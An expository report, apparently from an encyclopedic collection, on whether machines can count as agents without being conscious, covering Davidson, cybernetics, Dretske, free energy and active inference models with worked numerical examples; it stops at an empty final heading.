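# Attributing agency to artificial systems without appeal to consciousness

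## What it means to call a machine an agent without calling it conscious

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or reacting. A person exercises it when walking down a flight of stairs, but not when tripping and falling down them. Philosophers developed the idea to describe people and animals. Since the 1940s, engineers have built machines that it also seems to describe, from torpedoes that steer towards a ship to language models that write software for their users.

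Some researchers in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science try to leave a machine's inner life aside when they ask whether it really acts or intends anything. They use formal criteria, which are tests for agency stated in mathematics (probabilities, dynamics, information) with no mention of experience. If such a test is sound, a machine could pass it and count as an agent while the question of its consciousness stayed open.

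### Four ideas that usually come together

In healthy adults, acting, acting for a reason, having thoughts about things and being conscious nearly always occur together, so people easily assume that anything with one of these traits has the others. A machine may have some of them without the rest.

Acting is the broadest category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity such as a spider's, and intentional action. A spider crossing a floor moves its legs to get somewhere, but few people would say it has reasons for doing so. Intentional action is done for a reason, and philosophers usually explain it by a belief and a desire.

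Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is different from intending, despite the similar spelling. My belief that the shop is shut is about the shop even while I sleep and intend nothing. Not everyone uses the word this way. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, for instance, use it for the ability to ground one's actions in one's own beliefs, desires and plans, which is closer to intending.

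Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. People with a form of blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, respond to things in front of them while reporting no awareness of seeing them. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) doubt that these responses amount to agency, partly because the patients report no sense of being the one who acted. Blindsight is therefore good evidence that information can guide behaviour without awareness, but much weaker evidence that an agent can do without awareness altogether, especially since the patients are conscious people.

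### Belief, desire and the light switch

Most of this literature starts from Donald Davidson's account of intentional action, which he published in a 1963 essay and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on the light. Her reason consists of a "pro attitude" toward actions that turn on the light and a belief that flipping this switch is such an action. "Pro attitude" is Davidson's umbrella term for wanting, valuing or feeling bound to do actions of a certain kind. He calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason, and holds that it causes the action.

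Now suppose a prowler is outside, and the light warns him that someone is home. The woman has alerted him with the same finger movement, but not intentionally, because none of her beliefs or desires had anything to do with prowlers. Her action is intentional under one description and not under another, depending on her beliefs and desires.

A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. The woman might want light and know that the switch provides it, yet flip it only to test a fuse. Davidson argues that for "she did it because she wanted light" to be true, the reason must have caused the action, not merely fit it.

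Davidson's account does not appeal to experience. His list of pro attitudes includes urges, but it also includes economic prejudices and social conventions, and a state qualifies for the role by its content and what it causes. This does not settle whether an agent must be conscious, because Davidson was writing about people, whose consciousness nobody in the discussion doubted. A critic can accept the whole account and add that only conscious beings have desires.

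Writers on AI disagree about whether to keep the account. Wilson and colleagues keep it and look for mathematical counterparts of belief and desire inside a machine. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider its dependence on mental states a shortcoming because attributing such states to software remains speculative. They instead use conditions that an observer can check: interaction with an environment, autonomy, adaptability and goal-directed behaviour.

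### Torpedoes and thermostats

The argument about machines is older than Davidson's essay and began with wartime engineering. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the actual state of things and a target.

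*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies active behaviour as purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock is orderly but not purposeful, because it runs towards no final condition. A roulette wheel is not purposeful either, because its makers designed it for purposelessness. A gun can serve a purpose, but reaching the target is no part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because signals from the target correct its course as it moves.

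Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague in their definition of purposeful behaviour, so for precision they reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They also thought that the same analysis of behaviour would work for machines and organisms. They did not call their target-seeking torpedo an agent, and they did not mention thermostats. The thermostat later became the standard example because it uses the same kind of loop, in which the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature switches the heating on or off.

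The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that calling a torpedo purposeful confuses serving a purpose with having one. In his view, the torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but sinking the ship doesn't matter to the torpedo.

Fred Dretske, who restated his view in 1999, judged whether a system is an agent by how it came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions. Some internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings; the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state; and the correlation must be part of why the learning happened. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. It has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state because pecking then brought food. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates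 with low temperature and turns on the heating, but the manufacturer wired that connection and the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske therefore did not count it as an agent, nor did he count the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

Dennett questioned why learning should count when design and evolution do not, and Butlin concedes that the learning requirement still lacks a full justification. Butlin himself objects that Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, satisfies Dretske's conditions because it learned to output "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Yet it pursues no goal, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

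Butlin therefore adds the condition that the system must be able to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. Programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjust to rewards over a whole run of interaction, can meet it. One that learned to play Atari games could choose a move that gained no immediate points because it led to a position where points were available. Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial is a product of learning. Machine learning has made that hard to defend, but there is still a reason to deny that a thermostat is an agent, and it doesn't depend on whether the thermostat feels anything.

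In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study "as-if agents", systems whose behaviour matches what a rational agent would do, whether or not they are rational agents. They argue that a theory of agency should be able to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, and that it can do so while leaving open whether real agents need something more.

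### What computer scientists meant by "agent"

Software engineers needed the word "agent" for practical reasons and defined it less strictly. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) found two usages in their field. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or people, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. On the stronger notion, its makers also conceive of it or build it using concepts that normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

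Neither definition includes consciousness. But the word "either" makes the stronger one very broad, since a program could qualify through its designers' choice of vocabulary.

AI researchers inherited the weak notion, according to Wilson and colleagues, who think it too thin to capture what people recognise as agency in one another. Thirty years later, there is still no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A product could meet only one of these definitions. Lassiter and Bent point out that researchers who use the word without a shared definition may end up testing very different systems.

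### Why a criterion has to keep some things out

A formal criterion is appealing largely because nobody can currently measure experience in a machine, while anyone can record its behaviour and, if it is software, often inspect its internal states. Kagan and colleagues worry that if agency is judged only by outward performance, people will mistake mimicry for agency and then assign responsibility or moral standing to systems that warrant neither.

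A criterion for agency doesn't help if everything meets it. The standard example is a light switch, which the computer scientist Yoav Shoham described, in a passage quoted by Wooldridge and Jennings, as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current, with flicking the switch as our way of telling it what we want. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but Shoham objects that "it does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler account of how the switch works. McGregor and colleagues have since proved a more general result. In their framework, every system has at least one description, possibly trivial, on which it acts optimally towards some goal. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that such a description exists, and a useful criterion must require more.

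Kagan and colleagues propose one such requirement. They sort systems into three classes by how they process incoming information. In Class I, the output is just the input, scaled and with some noise added. In Class II, the system transforms the input by a fixed rule, and the input can't be recovered from the output. In Class III, the system's own past activity changes the rule. They treat being in Class III as necessary for agency, but not sufficient.

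The scheme excludes ordinary thermostats, as intended, but classifies them somewhat inconsistently. On/off thermostats are among the examples of Class I, while "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between fully on and fully off, are among those of Class II. Neither class qualifies as an agent. A bigger difficulty is that the proposal starts from the intuition that a thermostat is not an agent and then supplies a property that thermostats lack. Anyone who accepts the 1943 view that a torpedo can have a purpose will want to know why that property is the one that matters.

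### The mathematics in one small example

Most formal criteria use the same few tools, and a heating controller slightly cleverer than a thermostat is enough to show them. Each hour the controller either heats a house or leaves it cold. It has no direct way to detect whether anyone is home, only a motion sensor, which fires in 80 per cent of the hours when someone is in and in 10 per cent of the hours when nobody is. (There is a cat.)

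A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of inputs. "Heat if the sensor has just fired, otherwise don't" is a policy in which every probability is one or zero. A policy specifies what the device would do even after inputs it never receives, so it contains more than any log of past behaviour.

The controller's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choice in which the chooser cannot observe the true state and must infer it from observations. Here, the hidden state is whether the house is occupied. The model also specifies how likely each observation is in each state, how the state changes from one hour to the next given the action taken, and which outcomes are better.

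In this example, the prior probability that someone is home, before any reading, is 0.5. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each state by the probability of that reading in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The occupied state gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the empty state gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior probability that someone is home is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. If the sensor had not fired, the posterior would have been about 0.18.

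So much for something like a belief. For something like a desire, suppose that a person left in the cold complains nine times out of ten, that heating the house prevents all complaints, and that the owner, with an eye on the fuel bill, will put up with a complaint in one hour out of ten. The preferred distribution over outcomes is then 0.1 for a complaint and 0.9 for none. A divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The usual one, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, compares a predicted distribution Q with a preferred distribution P like this:

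D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as Q assigns more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under P. The controller takes whichever action gives the smaller sum.

| Sensor | Action | Predicted chance of a complaint | Divergence from preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | Heat | 0 | 0.11 |
| Fired | Leave cold | 0.80 | 1.36 |
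| Silent | Heat | 0 | 0.11 |
| Silent | Leave cold | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The system heats the house when the sensor fires and leaves it cold when the sensor does not. Wilson and colleagues interpret models of this kind as this example suggests, treating posteriors as beliefs and preferred distributions as desires, though their score for choosing actions is more elaborate.

For a single hour, however, a bare wire from the sensor to the heater would produce the same policy, and a wire stores no probabilities. This again raises the issue of Davidson's "because", that is, whether the machine acts because of its beliefs and desires. One can require that beliefs and desires operate inside the machine, or only that they describe what it does. In either case, one can doubt that numbers like these amount to beliefs and desires.

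Four positions divide the field. Free energy theorists hold that one can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as minimising a quantity called variational free energy, and that the richer models of this type, which include beliefs and plans, are models of agents. Those who follow Dennett's intentional stance hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Enactivists hold that only systems that keep themselves in existence, as living things do, are agents. Some philosophers hold that only something with experience can have intentions. If so, a formal criterion could at most identify systems that behave as if they had them.

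## How free energy models describe a system as an agent

The free energy principle is a general claim about systems that stay distinct from their surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first used it to explain how brains work, and he and his collaborators have since extended it to living things and physical objects in general. In models built on the principle, called active inference models, perception and action both reduce free energy.

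*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) traces free energy models back to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought of perception as unconscious inference about the causes of sensations. Later, Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators in machine learning noticed that approximate Bayesian inference optimises a quantity with the same mathematical form as Helmholtz's free energy, which measures how much of a system's energy is available to do physical work. The machine-learning quantity is also called free energy, although it measures probabilities rather than energy. Friston extended the approach to action. If perceiving means inferring the causes of present sensations, then acting can mean making predicted sensations come true.

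### Drawing a line around a thing

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do given that they exist, rather than what they must do in order to exist, as many biologists do. What things must do depends on what counts as a thing. The paper starts from a large set of variables that change over time, each influenced partly by other variables and partly by random noise. Friston and colleagues look for a cluster of variables that the rest of the world can affect only through a boundary. They call the cluster and its boundary a particle, whatever its size.

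Free energy models sort the variables into four groups. In a single cell, the internal states are those of the chemistry inside, the sensory states are those of the cell's surface, and the active states are those of the protein filaments beneath the surface, which the cell uses to move. All other states are external. External states do not directly influence internal or active states, and internal states do not directly influence external or sensory states, so the inside and outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states.

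The sensory and active states form the Markov blanket, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks. Given the states of the blanket, the inside of the system is statistically independent of the outside. For example, someone who knew everything that had happened at a cell's boundary would learn nothing more about its interior by studying its surroundings. Without that knowledge, the surroundings would be informative, because the inside and outside affect each other through the blanket.

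*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) points out that a blanket separates variables and need not be a surface in space, though the wall of a cell is both a blanket and a surface. The paper also explains that the definition begins with limits on influence because, if everything affected everything else, as in a gas, nobody could pick out one thing from the others.

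The heating controller from the previous section can be divided in the same way. The external states are whether anyone is home and how warm the house is. The motion sensor's reading is the sensory state, the setting of the heater's switch is the active state, and whatever the circuit stores is the internal state. A person in the house can affect the circuit only by setting off the sensor.

### What these authors call a belief

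Because the blanket connects the two sides, internal states carry information about external ones. Each history of the blanket has a most likely history of internal states and a probability distribution over what has been happening outside. As long as different blanket histories lead to different internal histories, each internal history corresponds to one distribution, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the system's belief about the outside. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, they expect this condition to hold for many systems, but they do not prove it for all of them.

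Suppose the heating controller did no calculation at all and merely stored a 1 if the sensor had just fired and a 0 if it had not. Given the figures in that example, the 1 goes with a probability of 0.89 that someone is home, and the 0 with a probability of 0.18. In this sense of the word, the controller has a belief of 0.89 in the presence of a person, although the number 0.89 appears nowhere in its circuits. (Strictly, the theory deals with quantities that vary continuously, and its straightforward form covers only things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones. A one-bit memory illustrates the pairing but is too small to be an official case.)

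Ramstead and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability distribution, which they distinguish from the everyday notion of a belief as something with content that can be true or false. Davidson's woman at the light switch has a belief in the everyday sense, and she could be wrong about the switch. Pairing internal states with probabilities does not by itself explain an action the way her belief does.

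### Variational free energy

The next ingredient is a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Let m be the model, o an observation, s the hidden state of the world, and Q(s) the current belief about that state. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, write variational free energy as

F = −log P(o|m) + KL[Q(s)‖P(s|o,m)]

The first term is the surprisal, which increases as the observation becomes less probable under the model. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure the heating controller used to compare predictions with preferences. Here it measures how far the current belief is from the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Because a divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal.

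Suppose two hidden states are equally likely beforehand, and an observation has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The overall probability of the observation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability is 0.8 for the first state and 0.2 for the second.

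| Belief in the first state | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.65 | 0.061 | 0.754 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.181 | 0.874 |

A system that ignores the observation and keeps its belief at 50/50 has a free energy of about 0.92. Free energy falls to the surprisal, 0.69, when the belief matches the posterior, and rises again if the belief becomes too confident.

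With two states, F is unnecessary because Bayes' rule gives the posterior directly. In a realistic case, calculating the surprisal would mean summing over every possible state of the world, which is infeasible. But F also equals the average, under Q, of ln Q(s) − ln P(s,o|m), which a system can calculate using only its current belief and the model. For the 50/50 belief, this is ½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), which again comes to 0.92. A system can therefore adjust its belief until F stops falling and end up close to the posterior without calculating it.

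Changing the belief reduces only the divergence. To reduce the surprisal, the system has to act to change what it observes. Beni and Friston give the example of an organism that senses too much warmth. It can update its belief and infer that it is hot, or it can move into the shade so that its temperature returns to what its model predicts.

If the model in the worked example had given the first state a prior probability of 0.9, the observation would have had a probability of 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.30 nats, while its absence would have had a surprisal of 1.35 nats. A system that did not get the observation but could bring it about could cut its surprisal by about one nat by doing so. The prior now serves as a preference, because the model gives high probability to the conditions in which the system normally lives, and action restores those conditions. As Kenny observes, this brings action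 into the theory without a separate notion of goals or rewards, whereas Davidson's account needs a desire in addition to the belief.

### Why a cup of tea qualifies

Defenders of the free energy principle acknowledge that it is extremely general. In their simplified account, Friston and colleagues call it "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. The free energy principle is mathematical, so no observation could refute it. Observations can test only a particular generative model proposed for a particular creature, and that model may be wrong.

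In the worked example, free energy fell because the belief moved towards the posterior, but in the general case the belief that goes with the most likely internal state equals the posterior by definition, so the divergence is zero from the start and the free energy equals the surprisal. Friston and colleagues ask whether talk of inference is then mere "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely path of such a system is also the path of a Bayesian filter, a method that engineers use to track a hidden quantity from noisy readings. This makes the description more than a figure of speech, but a system can follow the same path as a filter without estimating anything. In the paper on strange things, Friston and colleagues say only that it "looks as if" the inside is inferring the outside, so one can still object that the beliefs are only the modeller's.

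The set-up is also symmetrical. If we swap the label "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active", the simplified account applies equally well to the surroundings, which then track the system. By that reasoning, the surroundings also have beliefs about the system, as the sea would about a fish.

Beni and Friston use a cooling cup of tea as an example of attributing agency too generously. One can call room temperature the tea's goal, treat the gap between the two temperatures as an error, and describe the cooling as feedback that reduces the error. They accept that this is goal-directedness of a sort, and that the free energy principle can describe it. Yet the rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature, and can be explained accurately without attributing expectations to the tea. The example is slightly awkward because the theory is about things that stay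 distinct from their surroundings, while the tea ends up at room temperature. Still, if minimising free energy were enough for agency, the tea would be an agent, and the criterion would be no more useful than describing a light switch as a cooperative agent.

### Ordinary and strange particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues draw three distinctions among particles, each of which rules out some candidates for agency.

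A particle is active if it has active states and inert if it has none. An inert particle takes in influences but can't pass on what happens inside it, so nobody could observe whether its internal states track anything. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They think claims about inference therefore apply only to active particles, which keeps the theory from implying panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere.

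The next distinction is between dissipative and conservative particles. Random fluctuations knock a dissipative particle off its most likely path. In a conservative particle these fluctuations are negligible, so it responds to influences in a regular way. Requiring particles to be conservative rules out very little, because random fluctuations average out in large objects, and Friston and colleagues allow that all macroscopic particles may be conservative. Without noise, the sensory states fully determine what the particle does, and both its internal and its active states follow paths that minimise free energy. Friston and colleagues compare the result to a thermostat. They add that the lack of noise in the particle removes the symmetry between it and its surroundings, provided that the surroundings remain noisy.

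The most important distinction for agency is between ordinary and strange particles. In an ordinary particle, active states influence internal states directly. A strange particle is a conservative particle in which they do not. Its actions affect its internal states only by changing what it senses, so its internal states have the same relation to its own actions as to the outside world. The paired distribution therefore covers both the outside world and the particle's actions, and one can describe the particle as inferring what it is doing. According to the paper, this gives it the appearance of agency.

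The paper illustrates the idea with a fish. To an observer, the fish swims in search of food. In the model, the fish believes that the water happens to carry it in a way that brings food to its mouth, and its movements make this belief true. The fish infers its movements without recognising itself as their author. To do that, it would need a deeper model that includes beliefs about its own uncertainty. Kagan and colleagues might not consider such a fish an agent, because they treat the missing sense of authorship in blindsight as a reason not to count blindsight responses as agency.

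On its own, the condition on wiring is easy to meet. A household thermostat meets it, because the switch affects the temperature sensor only by warming the room. This wiring does not rule out the right pairing between internal states and probabilities, but whether the thermostat has that pairing depends on which of its parts one counts as internal. Friston and colleagues are openly vague about how far into the future the description of a strange particle has to reach. They allow for short-sighted particles that respond almost by reflex, as when a bacterium moves along a chemical gradient, and for far-sighted ones that show curiosity. A criterion that separates people from thermostats therefore needs to include a condition about time.

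### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief about observations that have already arrived. To choose between actions, a system needs a score for observations that it has not yet made. Expected free energy supplies one, and a common way to write it for a possible course of action is

G = KL[Q(o)‖P(o)] + the average, under Q(s), of H[P(o|s)]

The first term, risk, measures how much the outcomes predicted for that course of action differ from the preferred ones. The heating controller chose its actions by this term alone. The second term, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would remain even if one knew the hidden state. H stands for entropy, a measure of spread. Ambiguity is high when observations reveal little about the world, as in fog.

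Beni and Friston describe a person who wants to drink her tea without scalding her tongue. She can add cool milk or test the tea with a careful sip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tea is equally likely to be drinkable or scalding. Without milk, a sip will be pleasant with probability 0.8 if the tea is drinkable and 0.2 if it is scalding. If she adds milk first, the probability is 0.9 in either case.

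| Preferred outcomes | Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant half the time | Sip now | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pleasant half the time | Add milk first | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Pleasant nine times in ten | Sip now | 0.511 | 0.500 | 1.011 |
| Pleasant nine times in ten | Add milk first | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

A drinker who minds being scalded adds the milk, while one who doesn't care sips straight away. To see why, the same score can be written as the expected surprisal of the outcome under the preferred distribution, minus the expected information gain. For the indifferent drinker, both actions have an expected surprisal of 0.693 nats. Sipping now gains 0.193 nats of information about how hot the tea is, and adding milk first gains none, because the sip then feels the same however hot the tea was. The score therefore covers both preferences and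 information, so the system does not need a separate rule for when to explore.

### How far ahead an agent has to look

Beni and Friston use this machinery to say which goal-directed systems are agents. They start from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's view that an individual following a programme, such as a bird beginning its migration, can act purposefully, while a historical process such as evolution cannot. Beni and Friston replace Mayr's programme with temporal depth. They propose that agency proper requires a generative model that extends far enough in time to cover the consequences of actions the system might take, including those it does not take. A system with such a model can minimise expected as well as variational free energy. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", because the weather has no such model.

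The tea does not qualify as an agent because its present temperature and the room's temperature determine what it does next. Evolution is a harder case. Beni and Friston reject describing natural selection as if it expected certain genes to do better than others, although the description comes easily because evolution produces organisms that fit their surroundings so well. They cite Friston's earlier remark that selection takes place here and now, among organisms that already exist. Selection reduces surprisal, but it does not compare the surprisal that would follow from alternative courses evolution might take.

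Animals that anticipate events meet this criterion, and so do people. The tea drinker, for example, acts on what she expects from milk she has not yet poured. Single cells, and cells that cooperate to build an organ, do not meet it unless their models also have depth in time. Here Beni and Friston differ somewhat from the biologist Michael Levin, whose work on cells they otherwise build on. Levin sees goal-directedness and agency as a continuum across every level of biological organisation, and they want to distinguish different kinds along it.

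Their reason for excluding tea is stronger than their reason for excluding evolution. They can point out that a complete account of how tea cools never mentions expectations. They acknowledge that biologists find it useful to describe evolution in terms of prediction and error, but reply that evolution lacks temporal depth, which is the point in dispute. In practice, they seem to ask whether a good explanation of the system needs to mention expectations about the future. That is close to Dennett's approach, which judges a description by how well it predicts.

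The criterion does not mention experience, but its supporters do not separate agency from consciousness. Friston's remark about selection comes from a paper on self-consciousness, where he made it to avoid having to call evolution conscious. Kenny also reports that Friston considers this ability to look ahead a hallmark of conscious behaviour. One can accept temporal depth as a test of agency without accepting it as a test of consciousness, but for Friston a machine that passed would have some claim to both.

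Beni and Friston say little about artefacts, though they want a measure that applies to both natural and artificial systems. Applying their criterion to the report's earlier examples gives a fair idea of what it implies. A thermostat fails because it responds only to the present temperature. The target-seeking torpedo also fails, because it never compares its course with another. One version of the heating controller works out the chance of a complaint both if it heats the house and if it does not, so its model covers the consequences of an action it will not take. That model looks one hour ahead. The bare wire that produces the same behaviour has no such model, so the two devices receive different verdicts even though nobody could tell them apart by watching the heater.

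Although the controller was built in a factory, it meets Beni and Friston's definition of a self-organising system because it has internal states and a Markov blanket. They call temporal depth a measure but give it no units and no threshold that would exclude a depth of one hour, and they speak of minimal as well as advanced agency. On the most natural reading, the controller is an agent of a very minor kind, and a chess program that searches many moves ahead has a good deal more agency.

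### Active inference without expected free energy

Kenny challenges the role of expected free energy. Kenny aims to separate active inference, as a way of modelling perception and action, from the free energy principle, and to derive active inference with standard machine learning tools. The derivation starts from a hidden Markov model, in which the world moves step by step between states that the system cannot see, and each state produces observations.

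Kenny treats future observations as additional hidden variables. At any moment, the system has made some observations and has others still to make, up to a fixed planning horizon. Kenny looks for the distribution over the whole sequence, past and future, that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model, subject to two constraints: past observations must take the values they actually had, and future observations must depend on hidden states in the way the model specifies. This divergence is the sum of two parts, one for the past and one for the future. The past part is exactly variational free energy. The future part compares the states the system predicts with those its model makes likely, and does not contain expected free energy.

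Kenny also objects to the usual way of deriving expected free energy, which relies on two approximations. One treats the belief about future states as if future observations would not change it. The other replaces the model's joint probability of states and observations with a product that uses the system's approximate belief. If both held exactly, states and observations would be independent, and observing the world would yield no information about it. Yet expected information gain is one of the two terms in the result. Without the approximations, Kenny derives a version of expected free energy that nobody in the active inference literature had used before. It exceeds the divergence for the future by the entropy of the predicted observations.

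Some of the differences are practical. Each step of Kenny's procedure is guaranteed to reduce the quantity being minimised, and no such guarantee exists for expected free energy under any definition. But the drive to seek information is less explicit in Kenny's procedure, because minimising the divergence tends to increase information gain but does not have to. Kenny leaves it to be tested by experiment whether the extra entropy term would help a system that plans over long periods.

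If Kenny is right, there is a problem with defining an agent as a system that minimises expected free energy. Several quantities go by that name, the free energy principle does not determine which one to use, and a system can plan without minimising any of them. Beni and Friston's criterion still works if it is stated in terms of temporal depth, because Kenny's models have depth too. They have a planning horizon, and they can compare possible sequences of actions by predicting where each would lead and how far that is from what the system prefers. The heating controller makes much the same comparison, but Kenny applies it to hidden states, over as many steps as the horizon allows.

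In that form the criterion no longer depends on free energy theory, since any program that plans with a model of its world could satisfy it. It is still stricter than Butlin's condition that a system must produce outputs because of what they make possible later. A game-playing program can learn from experience that certain moves tend to help it win later, without a model that predicts what each move will lead to. Such a program can meet Butlin's condition but not Beni and Friston's criterion.

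## What simulations with free energy models have shown

A criterion based on looking ahead is easier to judge when someone has built a system that meets it. Friston and collaborators used a video game and two puzzles to distinguish intentional behaviour from simpler kinds. Wilson and colleagues quantified the agency of a simulated animal in a maze.

### Neurons that play Pong

The work on intentional behaviour grew out of an experiment with living cells. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022) describes how Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew mouse and human neurons on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity. They connected the chip to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and firing in other regions moved the paddle.

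Nobody knows what would act as a reward for a dish of neurons, so the experimenters could not train the cells with rewards. They relied on a prediction they drew from the free energy principle, that the cells would come to avoid unpredictable input. The cells received a brief, regular pulse across all the electrodes when they hit the ball, and four seconds of random stimulation when they missed. After a miss, the ball set off again in a random direction.

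The cultures hit the ball more often in the last fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five, while the control groups, such as chips with no cells on them, did not improve. In a further experiment, cultures showed no significant improvement over time if they got silence instead of noise after a miss, or if the ball just bounced back. Kagan and colleagues proposed that such cultures would meet a definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes.

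"Sentient" usually means able to feel, and many scientists disliked seeing it applied to a dish of cells. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), a group of thirty scientists, defended this reaction in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a deflationary sense, as a technical term of free energy theory like "surprise" or "belief". They suggested that future papers include glossaries.

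### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, include one. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour.

A system behaves reactively when it responds to a stimulus or holds a set point without anticipating what will follow. A thermostat does this, and so does a program trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which picks the action with the highest learned value in the present situation. The Atari-playing programs that satisfied Butlin's condition for agency can therefore be merely reactive in this scheme.

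"Sentient behaviour" is used here as a purely technical term for behaviour that comes from planning with a model of the sensory consequences of one's actions. It means roughly what the previous section called temporal depth. Friston and colleagues think insects might behave this way.

Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. This end state is a hidden state, whereas a merely sentient system has preferences about what it observes. Mammals might be capable of intentional behaviour.

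None of these definitions mentions experience, and Friston and colleagues leave open whether the same approach could explain feeling. Their conclusion departs slightly from their glossary by describing sentient agents as "aware of the consequences of their actions". The mathematics supports "aware" only in the sense that the system has a model of those consequences.

The definition of intentional behaviour implies that a baby could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states, and Friston and colleagues accept this. But babies seem to reach for objects such as spoons on purpose, which may be a reason to doubt the definition.

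### Planning backwards

A system that plans forwards soon has too many possible sequences of moves to evaluate. If it can move in four directions or stay put, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, sequences of twelve moves. Friston and colleagues avoid this problem with a procedure they call inductive planning, which starts from the goal.

In a maze, the procedure first marks the target square. It then marks every square from which one move could reach the target, then every square from which one move could reach those, and so on until it marks the square where the agent is. The number of rounds gives the length of the shortest route. In one example, the agent is twelve moves from its target in a maze with 100 squares. To arrive in twelve moves, it must next move to a square that the procedure had marked by the eleventh round, because no other square is within eleven moves of the target.

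The agent then chooses its move as follows:

P(u) = σ(−G − H)

Here u is a possible move, G is its expected free energy, and H is a large penalty for moves that lead to dead ends. The function σ turns the scores into probabilities, so that moves with lower scores are more likely. A merely sentient agent uses the same rule without H. Each square is either marked or not, so the computer works with true/false values instead of probabilities, which makes the procedure fast. The agent evaluates only its next move, but the penalty carries information back from a distant goal.

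This works only if the agent knows precisely what its goal is and which moves are possible. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also acknowledge that working backwards from a goal is an established technique in dynamic programming, which dates from the 1950s. A delivery robot that infers its position from noisy sensors and plans its route back from the customer's door would come close to meeting their definition of intentional behaviour. Some readers will say that the robot intends to reach the door, while others will conclude that the definition describes a good way to plan rather than what it is to intend something.

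### Results with and without a goal

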